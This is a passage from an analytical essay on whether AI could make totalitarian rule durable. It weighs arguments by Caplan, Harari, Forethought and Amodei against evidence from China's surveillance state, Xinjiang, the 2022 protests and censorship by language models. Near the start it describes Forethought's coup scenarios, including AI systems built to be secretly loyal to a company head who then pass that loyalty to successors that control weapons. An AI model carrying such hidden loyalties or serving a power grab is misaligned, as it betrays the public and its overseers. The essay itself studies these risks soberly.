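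They describe three ways in which this could happen. In the first, which happens openly, an army hurriedly buys robots to replace its soldiers during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. The head of state then gives an illegal order. In the second, the head of an AI company has his systems build a new generation that is secretly loyal to him. Those systems pass this loyalty on to their successors, and eventually some of the loyal systems run the army's weapons. In the third, a few people keep exclusive access to the most capable systems for hacking, strategy or weapons design.

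After seizing power, a plotter could replace even the allies who had helped him. Strikes and civil disobedience might achieve nothing if AI did the work. Forethought adds that the plotter could stay in power indefinitely by having AI systems preserve his goals. Clare also says this could solve the problem of succession.

This argument depends less on Hitler and Stalin than the others do. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 and notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Davidson told 80,000 Hours in an interview that military coups have been common when people could get away with them, and that democracy has been the exception for most of history. If a future dictator did not depend on subordinates, the change would be greater the more past dictators had depended on theirs.

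Amodei applies the same premise to repression. In his view, the need for human beings to carry out orders limits how repressive today's autocracies can be, because people often refuse to go beyond a certain degree of cruelty. An autocracy with powerful enough AI would have no such limit. He has in mind systems that surpass Nobel Prize winners in most fields and run in millions of copies, which he compares to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A government could use them as four kinds of tool:

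- Swarms of millions or billions of armed drones could defeat any foreign army and follow every citizen around at home.
- Surveillance systems could break into most of the world's computers, read everyone's communications, and list the people who disagree with the government, including those who have never said so.
- Propaganda systems could get to know individuals over months or years and bring many of them, perhaps most, to accept any ideology.
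- A strategic adviser, a "virtual Bismarck", could improve a government's diplomacy, military planning and economic policy, as well as its use of the other three tools.

The surveillance tool would come close to what Caplan thought a regime needed, because a list of people's unspoken opinions could include doubters in the Politburo. It would be less useful against opinions nobody had formed yet. Caplan says that Gorbachev's full intentions are still unclear and that Khrushchev's break with Stalinism may have been unforeseeable. Someone would also have to use the tool on the most powerful people in the country, who would have strong reasons to prevent it.

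Drones and automated surveillance are most directly relevant to Amodei's premise that repression is limited by its need for people to carry it out. That premise is hard to reconcile with the many officials under Hitler and Stalin who asked to kill more people than their orders required, but it fits Leipzig in 1989, where the security forces held back.

Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic governments with large datacentres on their territory, and AI companies. He includes democracies because so few people are needed to operate AI tools. The need for many officers to agree to an order offers little protection if a handful of people can command a drone army.

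Amodei answers several objections, including that nuclear weapons would deter a would-be conqueror. He replies that powerful AI might find nuclear submarines, influence the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He adds that a takeover by surveillance and propaganda might never reach a point where a nuclear response was clearly appropriate. He accepts that deterrence may still hold, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it.

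Amodei considers the objection that other countries could develop countermeasures, such as drones to fight drones. He replies that these would work only for a country with comparable AI, so the outcome depends on the balance of power, which a self-reinforcing lead could upset. He adds that even a stable balance would not protect people inside the autocracies, because each government could still repress a population that had no powerful AI.

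This last reply answers only part of Caplan's argument. Amodei may well be right that an unarmed population could not overthrow such a government. But Caplan thought the danger to a totalitarian regime came from its own elite, who could look at free countries and stop believing in the system. The elite could still do that as long as some of the competing powers were free. For Amodei's divided world to be as stable as Orwell's, propaganda would have to work on the elite too, or they would have to keep power for its own sake after they had stopped believing.

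Forethought's proposed safeguards include using several independent suppliers of military AI and putting different groups of weapons under different officers, so that nobody commands enough weapons to stage a coup. Hitler's government also divided its tasks among competing agencies, but this did little to restrain him, because each agency needed his favour. Divided control of AI would restrain a ruler only if some of the people who shared it did not owe their positions to him.

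### How likely is it?

Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He would lower this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raise it to 25 per cent if the number fell to one. With cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality, his estimate would be 3 per cent if parents were free to decide how to use it, and 10 per cent if governments regulated it extensively.

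These figures do not quite fit the rest of Caplan's chapter. If the risk is 25 per cent with a single remaining country and 5 per cent overall, the chance of ending up with a single country can be at most 20 per cent. Yet he writes that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. He may mean a union in which separate countries survive. Otherwise, if "likely" means more than an even chance, his premises imply a risk above 12 per cent. He did not claim much precision. In a post on Econlib in August 2008, he said that the thought of environmental or asteroid-defence campaigns leading to totalitarianism had never kept him awake.

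In a rough estimate for 80,000 Hours covering the next century, Clare puts the chance that technology will make permanent rule possible at 25 per cent, the chance that someone will then try it at 25 per cent, and the chance that the attempt will succeed at 5 per cent. Multiplying these gives a combined chance of about 0.3 per cent. The 5 per cent figure is low partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist. If it were 50 per cent, the combined chance would be about 3 per cent.

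Success in this calculation includes a decisive advantage over rivals. But Clare also describes a government that entrenches itself in one large country without dominating others, and he suggests that taking over one of today's great powers may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. The calculation seems to leave out at least some of these cases, so 0.3 per cent is probably too low an estimate of everything he is worried about.

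The two estimates look far apart partly because they cover different periods. A risk of 0.3 per cent in every century would add up to about 3 per cent over a thousand years, which is not far from Caplan's 5 per cent. This compares only their scale, because Caplan was estimating the chance of a world government and Clare was not, and nobody has a good reason to expect the risk to stay constant. Forethought describes the risk of an AI-enabled coup as "alarmingly high" but gives no number, and neither does Amodei.

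### Do these arguments need a myth?

These writers all take the weakness of past regimes as a premise, so their arguments do not require Hitler or Stalin to have had total control. Harari says the Securitate could not follow everyone, Forethought says dictators depend on other people, and Amodei says human reluctance limits repression. Historians who show that past regimes were even weaker do not refute the conclusion, though they can show that a writer has picked the wrong cause. This criticism applies most to Harari, who blames the volume of information, while the Soviet records point at least as much to false information.

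Caplan's argument, by contrast, requires that past regimes were strong enough to dominate their countries, but not that they knew everything. The Gestapo's records support him on this. His confidence that Nazi Germany could have lasted in peacetime is less well supported.

The arguments also predict different kinds of control, so the same evidence does not count equally against them all.

| Argument | Old limit that would disappear | Control it mainly predicts |
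|---|---|---|
| Caplan | Succession, comparison with freer countries | Durability |
| Harari | Too much information for the centre to process | Something close to total control, as well as a more efficient state |
| 80,000 Hours | Foreign rivals, resistance, succession | Durability, by way of effective domination |
| Forethought | Dependence on soldiers, officials and workers | Effective domination by one person or a small group, possibly durable |
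| Amodei | The need for human hands | Effective domination, and at the extreme something close to total control |

Evidence that an AI system misjudges what people think would seriously weaken Harari's claim about the bracelet and Amodei's claim about a list of silent dissenters. It would weaken Forethought's argument much less, because a ruler with a loyal robot army could tolerate knowing little about his subjects.

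None of the five mainly predicts mass atrocity, although all of them consider it. Stalin had already committed mass atrocities with telegrams and card files. Caplan suggests that some future technologies might make totalitarianism less violent, since a government that could make its people docile with drugs or genetic engineering would have less need to kill them.

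## China's digital surveillance as a test of the claims

China is the best available test of these arguments. A single party controls its police and courts, and many observers consider the country the most closely watched in the world. *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), reports that outside estimates of China's surveillance cameras generally run to hundreds of millions.

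China is an imperfect counterpart to Hitler's Germany or Stalin's Soviet Union. The Communist Party no longer tries to direct all of social life through terror, and the police closely watch only a small minority of people. The party had also ruled for more than sixty years before facial recognition spread, so AI cannot explain how it lasted that long. And the systems that Forethought and Amodei have in mind are far more capable than the ones Chinese police use. China can help show whether today's tools remove the old limits on information and coordination, but not whether a ruler could replace his soldiers with machines.

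### The Xinjiang platform

The closest parallel with the 1930s is in Xinjiang, a north-western region home to 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. In late 2016 the government began a crackdown there, and by credible estimates it held up to a million people in "political education" camps. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the software that guided much of the crackdown. The organisation obtained a copy of the phone app that officials used to communicate with the platform, and the Berlin security company Cure53 reverse-engineered it. The investigators had no password and could not connect to the central system, so the app's forms and code show what information officials had to collect and check, but not how the central computers analysed it.

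The platform gathered data from cameras, checkpoints and devices that identify nearby phones. It also drew on records of electricity use, petrol stations and parcel deliveries. Officials who visited homes added details such as a person's height, blood type, religious practice and car, all linked to a national identity number.

The platform then flagged people for attention. The app listed 36 types of person, many of which had no connection with violence. They included people who had stopped using a smartphone, seldom used their front door, or collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm". Many of the rules seem to have been simple conditions. For example, if the driver of a car was not its registered owner, the system flagged the case for investigation. Human Rights Watch concluded that the platform might be less sophisticated than the authorities advertised.

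The platform then sent an "investigative mission" to an official's phone. The official questioned the person or their relatives, often searched their phone for any of 51 suspicious tools, such as WhatsApp, and reported on a form whether the police should look further. One woman, whom Human Rights Watch calls Inzhu, lived abroad while her husband travelled back and forth to Xinjiang. Officials there found WhatsApp on his phone. He explained that phones in the other country came with it installed, and they asked for a receipt, which she sent. Shortly afterwards they took him to a camp.

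In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, according to a police bulletin in the China Cables, leaked documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to camps and detained another 706 on criminal charges. With so many cases in a week, officials can hardly have looked closely at most of them.

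This surveillance took a lot of labour. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 people from government offices, state companies and public institutions to visit and watch residents. If all of them had worked at once, there would have been one for every 65 Turkic Muslims, close to the ratio of Stasi officers and informers to East Germans. One official lamented that colleagues' eyes were red from working so hard to keep up with the platform.

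The app also monitored the officials, logging their location when they submitted information and scoring them on the tasks they completed. It compared what a household had reported with what visitors found, and it picked out gaps in the visitors' records, such as a missing electricity meter number. An official who invented a visit therefore ran a risk of being caught that Stalin's district officials seldom faced. But the app could check that officials had done the work more easily than it could check that their findings were true, and it could not check a judgement, such as whether a neighbour "acts suspiciously". Officials who failed to meet the campaign's demands were in danger themselves, especially if they belonged to a minority, and they had written instructions that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken". As in 1937, an official was probably safer reporting too many suspects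 than too few.

Xinjiang is strong evidence that digital surveillance can serve mass repression, but weaker evidence that it gives a government accurate knowledge, because the rules were so broad that the surveillance platform did not need to identify who was dangerous.

### Informers and party committees

The fullest account of how the system works outside Xinjiang is *The Sentinel State* (2024) by Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College. Pei argues that the system relies mainly on labour and organisation, with technology as an addition. He worked mainly from yearbooks in which thousands of local governments report their accomplishments, because they inadvertently include some sensitive figures.

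In *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (China Leadership Monitor, 2024), Pei estimates that the most ordinary kind of informer makes up 0.7 to 1.1 per cent of China's population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people, not counting others recruited by the police. Most informers are unpaid. The party can get their help because it controls much of the economy and can improve or ruin a person's prospects. Their help lets China manage with comparatively few professionals. At the Stasi's ratio it would need about 8.5 million secret police, but its entire uniformed police force is about 2 million.

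Most of what the informers report has little to do with dissidents. Pei told Cheung (2024), in *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*, that only about 3 per cent of it counts as "enemy intelligence", such as what a known critic is planning. The rest covers what is going on in society, which can warn the government of trouble. A police gazette from Shaanxi province reports that, of the spies the police run themselves, about a tenth infiltrate suspected gangs, dissident groups and underground churches, two-fifths watch places such as railway stations and libraries, and the other half pass on whatever they hear.

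The state mainly watches people officials have already listed. Pei estimates that the two main lists cover between 7.3 and 12.7 million people, slightly under 1 per cent of the population. They include repeat petitioners, former soldiers and members of banned religious groups. Officials and informers have to check the whereabouts of many of them in person.

Pei calls the arrangement "distributed surveillance". In The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024), he says the work is divided among many bureaucracies, universities, state companies and neighbourhood committees, at every level of the state. Nazi polycracy could be described the same way, but its rival agencies often had only Hitler to settle their disputes, and he preferred not to. In China, a party body called the political-legal committee coordinates the security agencies at each level. The central committee sets an agenda once a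 year, and local committees pass it down in a series of meetings. The two secret services also have fairly distinct tasks. Pei explains elsewhere that the Ministry of Public Security does most of the domestic political spying, while the Ministry of State Security concentrates on people with suspected foreign connections and on ethnic minorities.

If this is right, the Chinese state has used committees rather than AI to reduce one of the worst sources of friction in Nazi rule. Pei thinks committees coordinate surveillance far better than technology does.

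Pei's evidence may overstate how well the system works, though. An official who wanted to appear diligent could count informers who never reported anything, much as Soviet managers reported output that was never produced. Yearbooks that celebrate the year's achievements are also unlikely to include much about quarrels between agencies. Pei calls his estimate of the number of informers rough. He also says that outsiders know very little about how the high-tech part of the system works, because most of their evidence is about the equipment police have bought.

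### Facial recognition and unrest

Purchase records can reveal more than that when compared with later events. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested whether facial recognition reduces unrest in China's prefectures, the administrative units below the provinces. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database that extracts events from news reports. They also searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 purchases by police and other public-security bodies from companies that make facial-recognition software.

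Local police tend to buy facial recognition software after unrest, so comparing places with more and less of it would be misleading. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation. A prefecture with a lot of the software might therefore have a lot of unrest even if the software worked.

The economists got round this by using the weather. On a day when there is unrest elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder or poor visibility affect whether people also protest in a particular prefecture. A statistical procedure picked the combinations that best predicted unrest out of 18 weather measurements. Since no official controls the weather, the economists could then ask whether equally favourable conditions led to less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition. In simplified form,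 their main result is:

unrest = 0.92 × weather − 0.23 × (weather × police AI) + other terms

In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, a one standard deviation increase in favourable weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation above average, the rise was 0.69, about a quarter less. In places that had bought surveillance cameras along with the software, the effect of weather on unrest fell by at least half. Neither cameras without the software nor facial recognition bought by bodies outside public security, such as hospitals and schools, had such an effect. This counts against the explanation that well-run places both buy more technology and have less unrest.

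The estimate is imprecise, and by the usual statistical standard the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. Although the weather was outside officials' control, they chose how much software to buy, and a prefecture that bought a lot may also have tightened its policing in other ways. Beraja and colleagues checked for one of these, police hiring, and the result hardly changed. Only about a quarter of the episodes in their data were protests and the rest were demands and threats, but the pattern was similar for all three.

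The study is still the best evidence that AI strengthens a government's hold on its population, and it measures the kind of control that matters for effective domination. It also suggests that the technology was far from giving total control, since much of the weather's effect remained even in well-equipped prefectures. The economists say they do not think China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

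They also found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying the software, and that a larger share of the recruits went to desk jobs. This is compatible with Pei's emphasis on labour because the two findings are about different people. A facial-recognition camera can replace some of the officers who patrol a street, but it is a poorer substitute for a colleague or a shopkeeper who hears what someone says in private.

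### Separate databases and false reports

China's social credit system is a collection of separate schemes, not the single score for every citizen that people outside China often imagine. Courts and ministries keep their own blacklists, such as the Supreme People's Court's list of people who have failed to pay what a court ordered, and some cities have run points schemes. Pei expects social credit to be less successful than "grid management", which divides neighbourhoods into units of about 1,000 people, each with a paid attendant who reports problems through a phone app. He told Cheung that social credit is technically much harder. But he considers the grids unfinished too, because the attendants cost money and their reports are difficult to combine.

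The police have had similar trouble with their own records. When someone in Xinjiang disappeared from the platform's tracking, an official had to investigate and could record on a form that the person had left the region. Human Rights Watch infers that the platform was probably not connected to police systems elsewhere, which could have supplied that answer. Several years later, The Star's *China's police pledge to build new quality combat capacity* (2024) reported that provinces and cities were still calling for a centralised system to hold police data. Ryan and colleagues note that recognising a face in the street is much easier than getting that information to the right department in time to act on it.

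Technology can remove limits such as missing connections between databases, and there are signs that it is doing so. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes a leaked police platform for tracking foreigners in Zhangjiakou, a city near Beijing. Sophia Yan, a former China correspondent for The Telegraph, found that it had recorded her at one intersection 78 times and logged her visits to supermarkets and underground stations. It also had a diagram of her associates, of the kind the tsarist police had tried to draw by hand on a card. The data came from both official and private cameras, including some on ski lifts. The platform appears to have been a demonstration, but it contained records of real people.

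The leak also exposed a weakness, because an outside researcher got into the system and was surprised at how easy it was. A state that puts its surveillance data into one database gives a thief or a disloyal official much more to take. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Mei (2026) raises the broader possibility that AI-enabled policing will create new vulnerabilities while removing old ones.

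False reports are a harder problem. In 2026 an explosion at the Liushenyu coal mine in Shanxi province killed 82 miners. According to HRIC, investigators found falsified plans of the mine and records of repairs and closures that had never happened. The authorities could not account for 123 of the 247 people who had been underground. Like managers under Stalin, the mine's managers had reasons to deceive their superiors, and hundreds of millions of cameras in streets and stations did not stop them. Underground sensors might have helped, but only if the managers could not tamper with them.

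AI is another subject on which officials have reason to exaggerate, because the government is enthusiastic about it. Ryan and colleagues warn that both the agencies that adopt these systems and the companies that sell them gain by making them look advanced and in line with national policy. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) describes a police equipment exhibition in Beijing in June 2026, where manufacturers showed cameras that they said could measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation". In The New York Times' *China's security state sells an AI dream*, a representative of the speech-recognition company iFlytek says its software can infer that a caller is alluding to a crime. These are sales claims, and a local police chief who has spent heavily on such a product has little reason to tell Beijing that it does not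 work.

Local governments also pay about 85 per cent of the cost of domestic security, and Pei notes that many are now short of funds. Facial-recognition cameras need constant cleaning because China is dusty.

### The protests of November 2022

In late November 2022, after a fire in a locked-down part of Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, people in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities protested against the government's severe Covid restrictions. Many held up blank sheets of paper. The government had facial recognition, phone tracking and millions of informers, but the protests still took it by surprise.

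Pei gives two explanations. One is that the system watches known threats, and most of the protesters were not on any list. The same was true of the protesters in East Germany in 1989. The other is that the authorities reacted slowly. The protests broke out on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty. Officials in Shanghai had to wait for instructions from Beijing, and the Politburo did not meet that day. Pei thinks a government has about 24 hours to suppress a protest before others copy it.

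Better detection would have done little to shorten the delay. Officials in Shanghai could see the crowd without AI, but they did not want to decide alone how to respond. Stalin's subordinates also referred decisions upwards to avoid blame, and the problem may get worse as a ruler concentrates power in his own hands.

The police did better afterwards. Ryan and colleagues report that they tracked down even protesters who had covered their faces and had no contact with officers, visited them at home and warned them never to protest again. But Pei says that a mask or a hat makes facial recognition very difficult, and that wrapping a phone in foil stops the police from tracking it. Both accounts can be right, because a masked protester may still be carrying a phone, and few people who join a crowd on impulse will have shielded theirs.

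The visits to some masked protesters do not show what share of the crowd the police identified, but the Stasi would have struggled to identify masked protesters at all. In Leipzig in 1989, people who had never been dissidents could join a crowd of tens of thousands with a fair chance of remaining anonymous. If the police can find such people later, they can deal with them one at a time after everyone has gone home, instead of breaking up the crowd that night. This takes fewer officers and gives those officers less reason to refuse.

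It is harder to say whether this prevented further protests, because the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions in early December, so people also had less to protest about. The episode is evidence of effective domination, since no opposition organisation came out of it. But it suggests that crowds of unknown people could still put pressure on the government, or at least hasten a change it was already considering.

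### Language models in police work

The police have since begun to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for tasks such as searching video. A Hikvision manager told the Financial Times that officers no longer have to review footage by hand, since they can type a description, such as a woman in a red hat, and the system finds the clips. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* summarises the newspaper's investigation and adds that new cameras can automatically raise an alarm when they detect a crowd forming. These tools remove one of the most obvious limits on earlier secret police, which was that an officer could watch only one place at a time. Until recently, a Chinese officer with a thousand cameras could watch little more than a Gestapo officer could.

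Models also help to combine records. Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that it had added DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, to its "City Brain", which combines data from across the city. Many local police bureaus made similar announcements that year. Ryan and colleagues cite a bureau in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu province, which said its system could analyse suspects' movements and help decide where to send officers.

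AI can save the police a lot of work, at least by their own account. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice describes a fraud case in which an AI system blocked a transfer of 500,000 yuan within ten minutes, traced 87 linked accounts, and helped the police arrest nine suspects within three days. Such a case would normally have occupied five or six officers for two weeks. A police official in Kunshan, near Shanghai, said that AI had helped solve 609 fraud cases there and had made the work more than five times as efficient. These cases involve fraud rather than dissent, but tracing the accounts linked to a swindler is much the same task as tracing the friends of a protester.

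*AI-empowered safety* (2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, goes further, calling AI a main driver of China's growing safety and citing a 12.8 per cent fall in criminal cases in 2025. Many other things affect crime, and the police who report the figure also want credit for the fall. Ryan and colleagues judged in December 2025 that the use of generative AI in these surveillance networks was still at a fairly early stage.

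Some agencies are trying to close the gap that the 2022 protests exposed. Police in Fujian province have patented a system that combines sound sensors, cameras and official reports to detect "potential mass incidents" early, according to AsiaNews' *Beijing is testing algorithms to 'prevent' social unrest* (2026). HRIC reports that a Chinese company, Geedge Networks, is developing tools that use people's internet activity, location and phone records to estimate their "political risk" before they have done anything in public. A patent or a product in development shows what the police want, but it doesn't show that the technology works. Predicting which policy will anger people who have been quiet until now is much harder than noticing a crowd in its first minutes, which is a fairly well-defined task. DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, expects language models to take over the job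 of using on-screen data to coordinate police units, but it also expects people to remain inventive and unpredictable when officials blunder.

Pei believes the system works well only while it has few people to watch, and that it could be overwhelmed if an economic slump drove another 1 per cent of the population to protest. Language models probably increase the number of people it can watch, because they can go through far more messages and footage than the police could before. They help less with tasks that need people on the spot. Around politically sensitive dates, local authorities sometimes assign five people to watch one important target. Doing that for everyone on Pei's lists would take more than 36 million people, even by his lowest estimate of how many are listed.

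## Whether AI can read and shape what a censored population thinks

A government can find out what people think only if it has enough labour to go through what they say and write, the people are honest, and the ruler is willing to hear the result. AI has made the labour much cheaper, but that does not by itself make people honest or rulers willing to listen.

### What it would cost to read everything

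In 1935, a Prussian Gestapo officer who did nothing but watch people would have had about seven seconds a week for each person in his charge. A rough calculation shows how much language models have changed this. It assumes a country of 1.4 billion people, about as many as China has, whose government could record and transcribe every word they spoke.

1. If each person speaks 16,000 words a day, a common estimate for adults, the country produces 22.4 trillion words a day.
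2. Language models break text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At 1.3 tokens per word, the day's speech comes to about 29 trillion tokens.
3. If a cheap model costs 10 US cents for every million tokens it reads, one reading of the day's speech costs about $2.9 million. A year of this costs about $1.1 billion.

At 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, it would take about 187 million people to read as much.

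The price is an assumption, and the total leaves out the cost of microphones, transcription and the model's output. But the conclusion holds even if the true total is much higher. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), by the Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law, cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent the equivalent of $198.5 billion on "stability maintenance" in 2019. Reading all speech would cost about 0.5 per cent of that, or about 5 per cent if the price were ten times higher. Reading written messages would cost even less, because they are already digital and most people type far fewer words than they speak.

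Chinese internet companies have already automated much of this work. Margaret Roberts told Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that when she and Jennifer Pan began studying Chinese censorship, large numbers of people read posts and decided which ones to delete. Platforms such as WeChat and Weibo now use AI for the initial scan and send doubtful cases to human reviewers, according to Law. TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset that appears to be meant for censorship by a language model. According to AiNews, its instructions covered corruption, police abuse, rural poverty, and historical analogies that hint at criticism of the government. A language model can often work out what the writer means by such analogies, most of which a list of banned words would miss.

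Pan doubts that the saving is certain, because the same models also produce text, which may leave a censor with more to read than before. That could well happen online, but not with speech, since AI does not make people talk more.

### Honest data

Harari argued that AI could turn the concentration of information, once a handicap for dictators, into an advantage. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that he misidentified the handicap, because autocrats suffer less from having too much information than from having too little that is true.

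Every government needs to find out how its decisions turned out. Democracies learn, imperfectly, from elections, newspapers and protests. Autocracies that suppress these need substitutes, and for decades China's leaders relied on a few statistics such as economic growth. They promoted local officials whose regions grew quickly, so officials manipulated the figures or chased short-term growth and left the debt and pollution to their successors. In late 2019, officials in Wuhan did not use the online system that China had built after the 2003 SARS epidemic for reporting infectious diseases. They punished doctors who raised the alarm about a new illness, and until an important local political meeting was over, they kept announcing no new cases.

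A machine trained on such figures would give misleading results, much as false factory returns misled Stalin. Farrell and colleagues expect machine learning to add errors of its own. Suppose the police train a system on past arrests to decide where to send officers. It sends them to neighbourhoods with many past arrests, they make more arrests there, and the new arrests seem to confirm the system's choice. Residents can protest in a democracy, but in an autocracy protest is dangerous and the officials who run the system may share its bias, so the error can grow without anyone at the top noticing.

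Farrell later described the essay's arguments as plausibility claims, and wrote in Farrell (2023), *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, that nobody should have staked their life on them. Most of the examples also concern figures that officials supply, whereas a government that reads messages straight from people's phones does not have to ask a local official what they contain. Margaret Roberts similarly told Truex that a machine might ease the principal–agent problem in surveillance because the government would no longer depend on people with their own incentives.

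But officials can spoil automated data too, if they control part of the system. During the pandemic, Chinese phone apps gave people a green, yellow or red health code, and a red code could confine them to their homes. In 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province tried to travel to a protest after a corruption scandal caused a run on the banks. Local officials reportedly stopped them by turning their codes red (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026, *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*). Anyone in Beijing who took the codes at face value would have mistaken a protest about money for a health risk.

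### Yang's experiment with ten million posts

Data that no official has altered can also mislead a government, because people who fear punishment hide their views. An AI trained on what they say therefore has few examples of the views the government most wants to detect. Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, calls this the authoritarian data problem.

An AI censor might learn from a million posts, each labeled harmless or forbidden. Thousands of the posts complain about food prices, but almost none call for the leader to resign, because people are afraid to write that. The censor becomes good at judging complaints about prices. Then a disaster makes people angry enough to write what they had been holding back, and the censor has to judge sentences unlike any it learned from.

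Yang tested the argument with ten million posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. According to Farrell, Yang scored the posts with a political-sensitivity model from an unnamed Chinese social media company, which let him approximate the methods Chinese censors use. He then examined how accurately AI censored posts under different levels of repression.

The AI censor's accuracy fell as earlier censorship and repression increased. It fell further during political crises, when people wrote more openly. When Yang added more posts from the same censored source, accuracy improved only negligibly, since even a million more cautious posts would contain hardly any of what people had held back. Accuracy improved significantly when he added posts on similar subjects that Chinese speakers had written on Twitter, free of Chinese censorship. In the abstract of *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian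 Control*, Yang calls it ironic that the free world can help an autocracy to censor.

The experiment is the best direct evidence that repression damages the tools of repression, but it measures something fairly narrow. A censor that has trouble with rare and dangerous posts may work well enough in quiet times, when almost nobody writes them. It would fail mainly in a crisis, when a government most needs it. The company's model may also have had the same weakness that Yang was trying to measure, in which case its scores would have missed some sensitive posts.

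Foreign data is only a partial remedy. Law points out that people on Weibo use puns and coded phrases that seldom appear on Western platforms, and he cites simulations in which outside data did not fully make up for the bias. Yang and Roberts (2023) argue in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from open societies helps autocracies repress, while data from censored societies distorts the AI of democracies.

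This dependence on open societies complicates Caplan's fear of a totalitarian world government. He thought such a government would be stable partly because its leaders would have no freer country to look at. But its censors would also have no open society to learn from. They could use archives from before the takeover, though their language would slowly go out of date.

### Newer models and private messages

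A language model of 2026 can probably recognise a new slogan much better than the kind of censor Yang studied. It has learned from an enormous amount of text from around the world, including Chinese written outside the censors' reach, so Yang's remedy is partly built in. Officials can also describe in ordinary words what they want it to find, instead of collecting thousands of examples.

Chinese law handicaps the country's own models here by requiring them to restrict political content. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question a hundred times. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. Models from outside China refused less than 3 per cent of the time.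 About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

Pan and Xu caution that their comparison does not prove regulation caused the gap. But the gap was much smaller on less sensitive subjects, and ChatGLM, which had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models, came out before the rules took effect in August 2023.

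An AI censor that mistakes Liu Xiaobo for a Japanese scientist will probably miss allusions to him. Roberts thinks this could undermine a government that relies on its own AI. However, a model that refuses to give an answer may still be able to give it. When Pan asked DeepSeek about visiting a section of the Great Wall, it gave her useful information until it reached Mao Zedong, and then the entire conversation vanished. In such cases the censorship comes from a filter on top of the model, and the police could remove that filter. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training, so users can retrain the models to weaken their restrictions. Pan mentions this as a hopeful sign for citizens, but a security ministry could retrain the models too.

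The authoritarian data problem is probably a weaker limit on censorship than it was a few years ago, but it is still a serious limit on measuring opinion. A model can learn from text written abroad how an angry citizen might talk, but not how many citizens at home are angry.

A system can be useful to the police without revealing what people think. In *AI-tocracy: How Automated Censorship Works in China*, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) examined an automated system that a leading Chinese internet company had put on the market. Its decisions differed noticeably from those of human censors, but they concluded that its main strength was in sorting information and building profiles of users on a large scale.

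Chinese platforms scan private messages, which might offer a way round self-censorship because people are franker with friends than in public. In September 2025, microphones at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Law describes a WeChat user who sent a colleague a joke about Xi and immortality. The message appeared on the sender's computer but disappeared from his phone, and the colleague never received it. WeChat also blocked the same phrase when another user tried it.

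When WeChat blocked the joke, it also revealed that it was reading private messages. A government that wants to know what people say in private has to listen without reacting, because people become more careful once they notice. Drinkers in Augsburg's pubs seem to have become more careful in the 1930s. A government that punishes people for what it overhears will therefore learn less, unless it acts rarely or hides how it found out.

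Many autocracies do the opposite and exaggerate what they can see. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching. The Nazi press bluffed in the same way in 1933 when it wrote that the secret police heard everything. The bluff makes people obey, but it also makes them hide their opinions. It may still serve effective domination on balance, even though the government learns less about what people think.

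### Searching for conspirators

Amodei imagines a government that uses AI to list everyone who disagrees with it, including people who have never said so. If the government used such a list to find active conspirators, most of the people it flagged would probably not be conspirators, because conspirators are very rare in most populations.

Suppose that a population of 100 million includes 10,000 conspirators, and that a test correctly flags 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. The test flags 9,900 conspirators and 999,900 innocent people, so only about one in every hundred people it flags is a conspirator.

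Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that this is one of the main reasons AI will not produce a perfect police state. Even with better computers, the authorities must choose between a less sensitive test, which misses more real opponents, and a more sensitive one, which leads them to harass more innocent people, who may then turn against them. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that people change their behaviour once they learn what the test measures, and that officials and suppliers have reasons to exaggerate how well it works.

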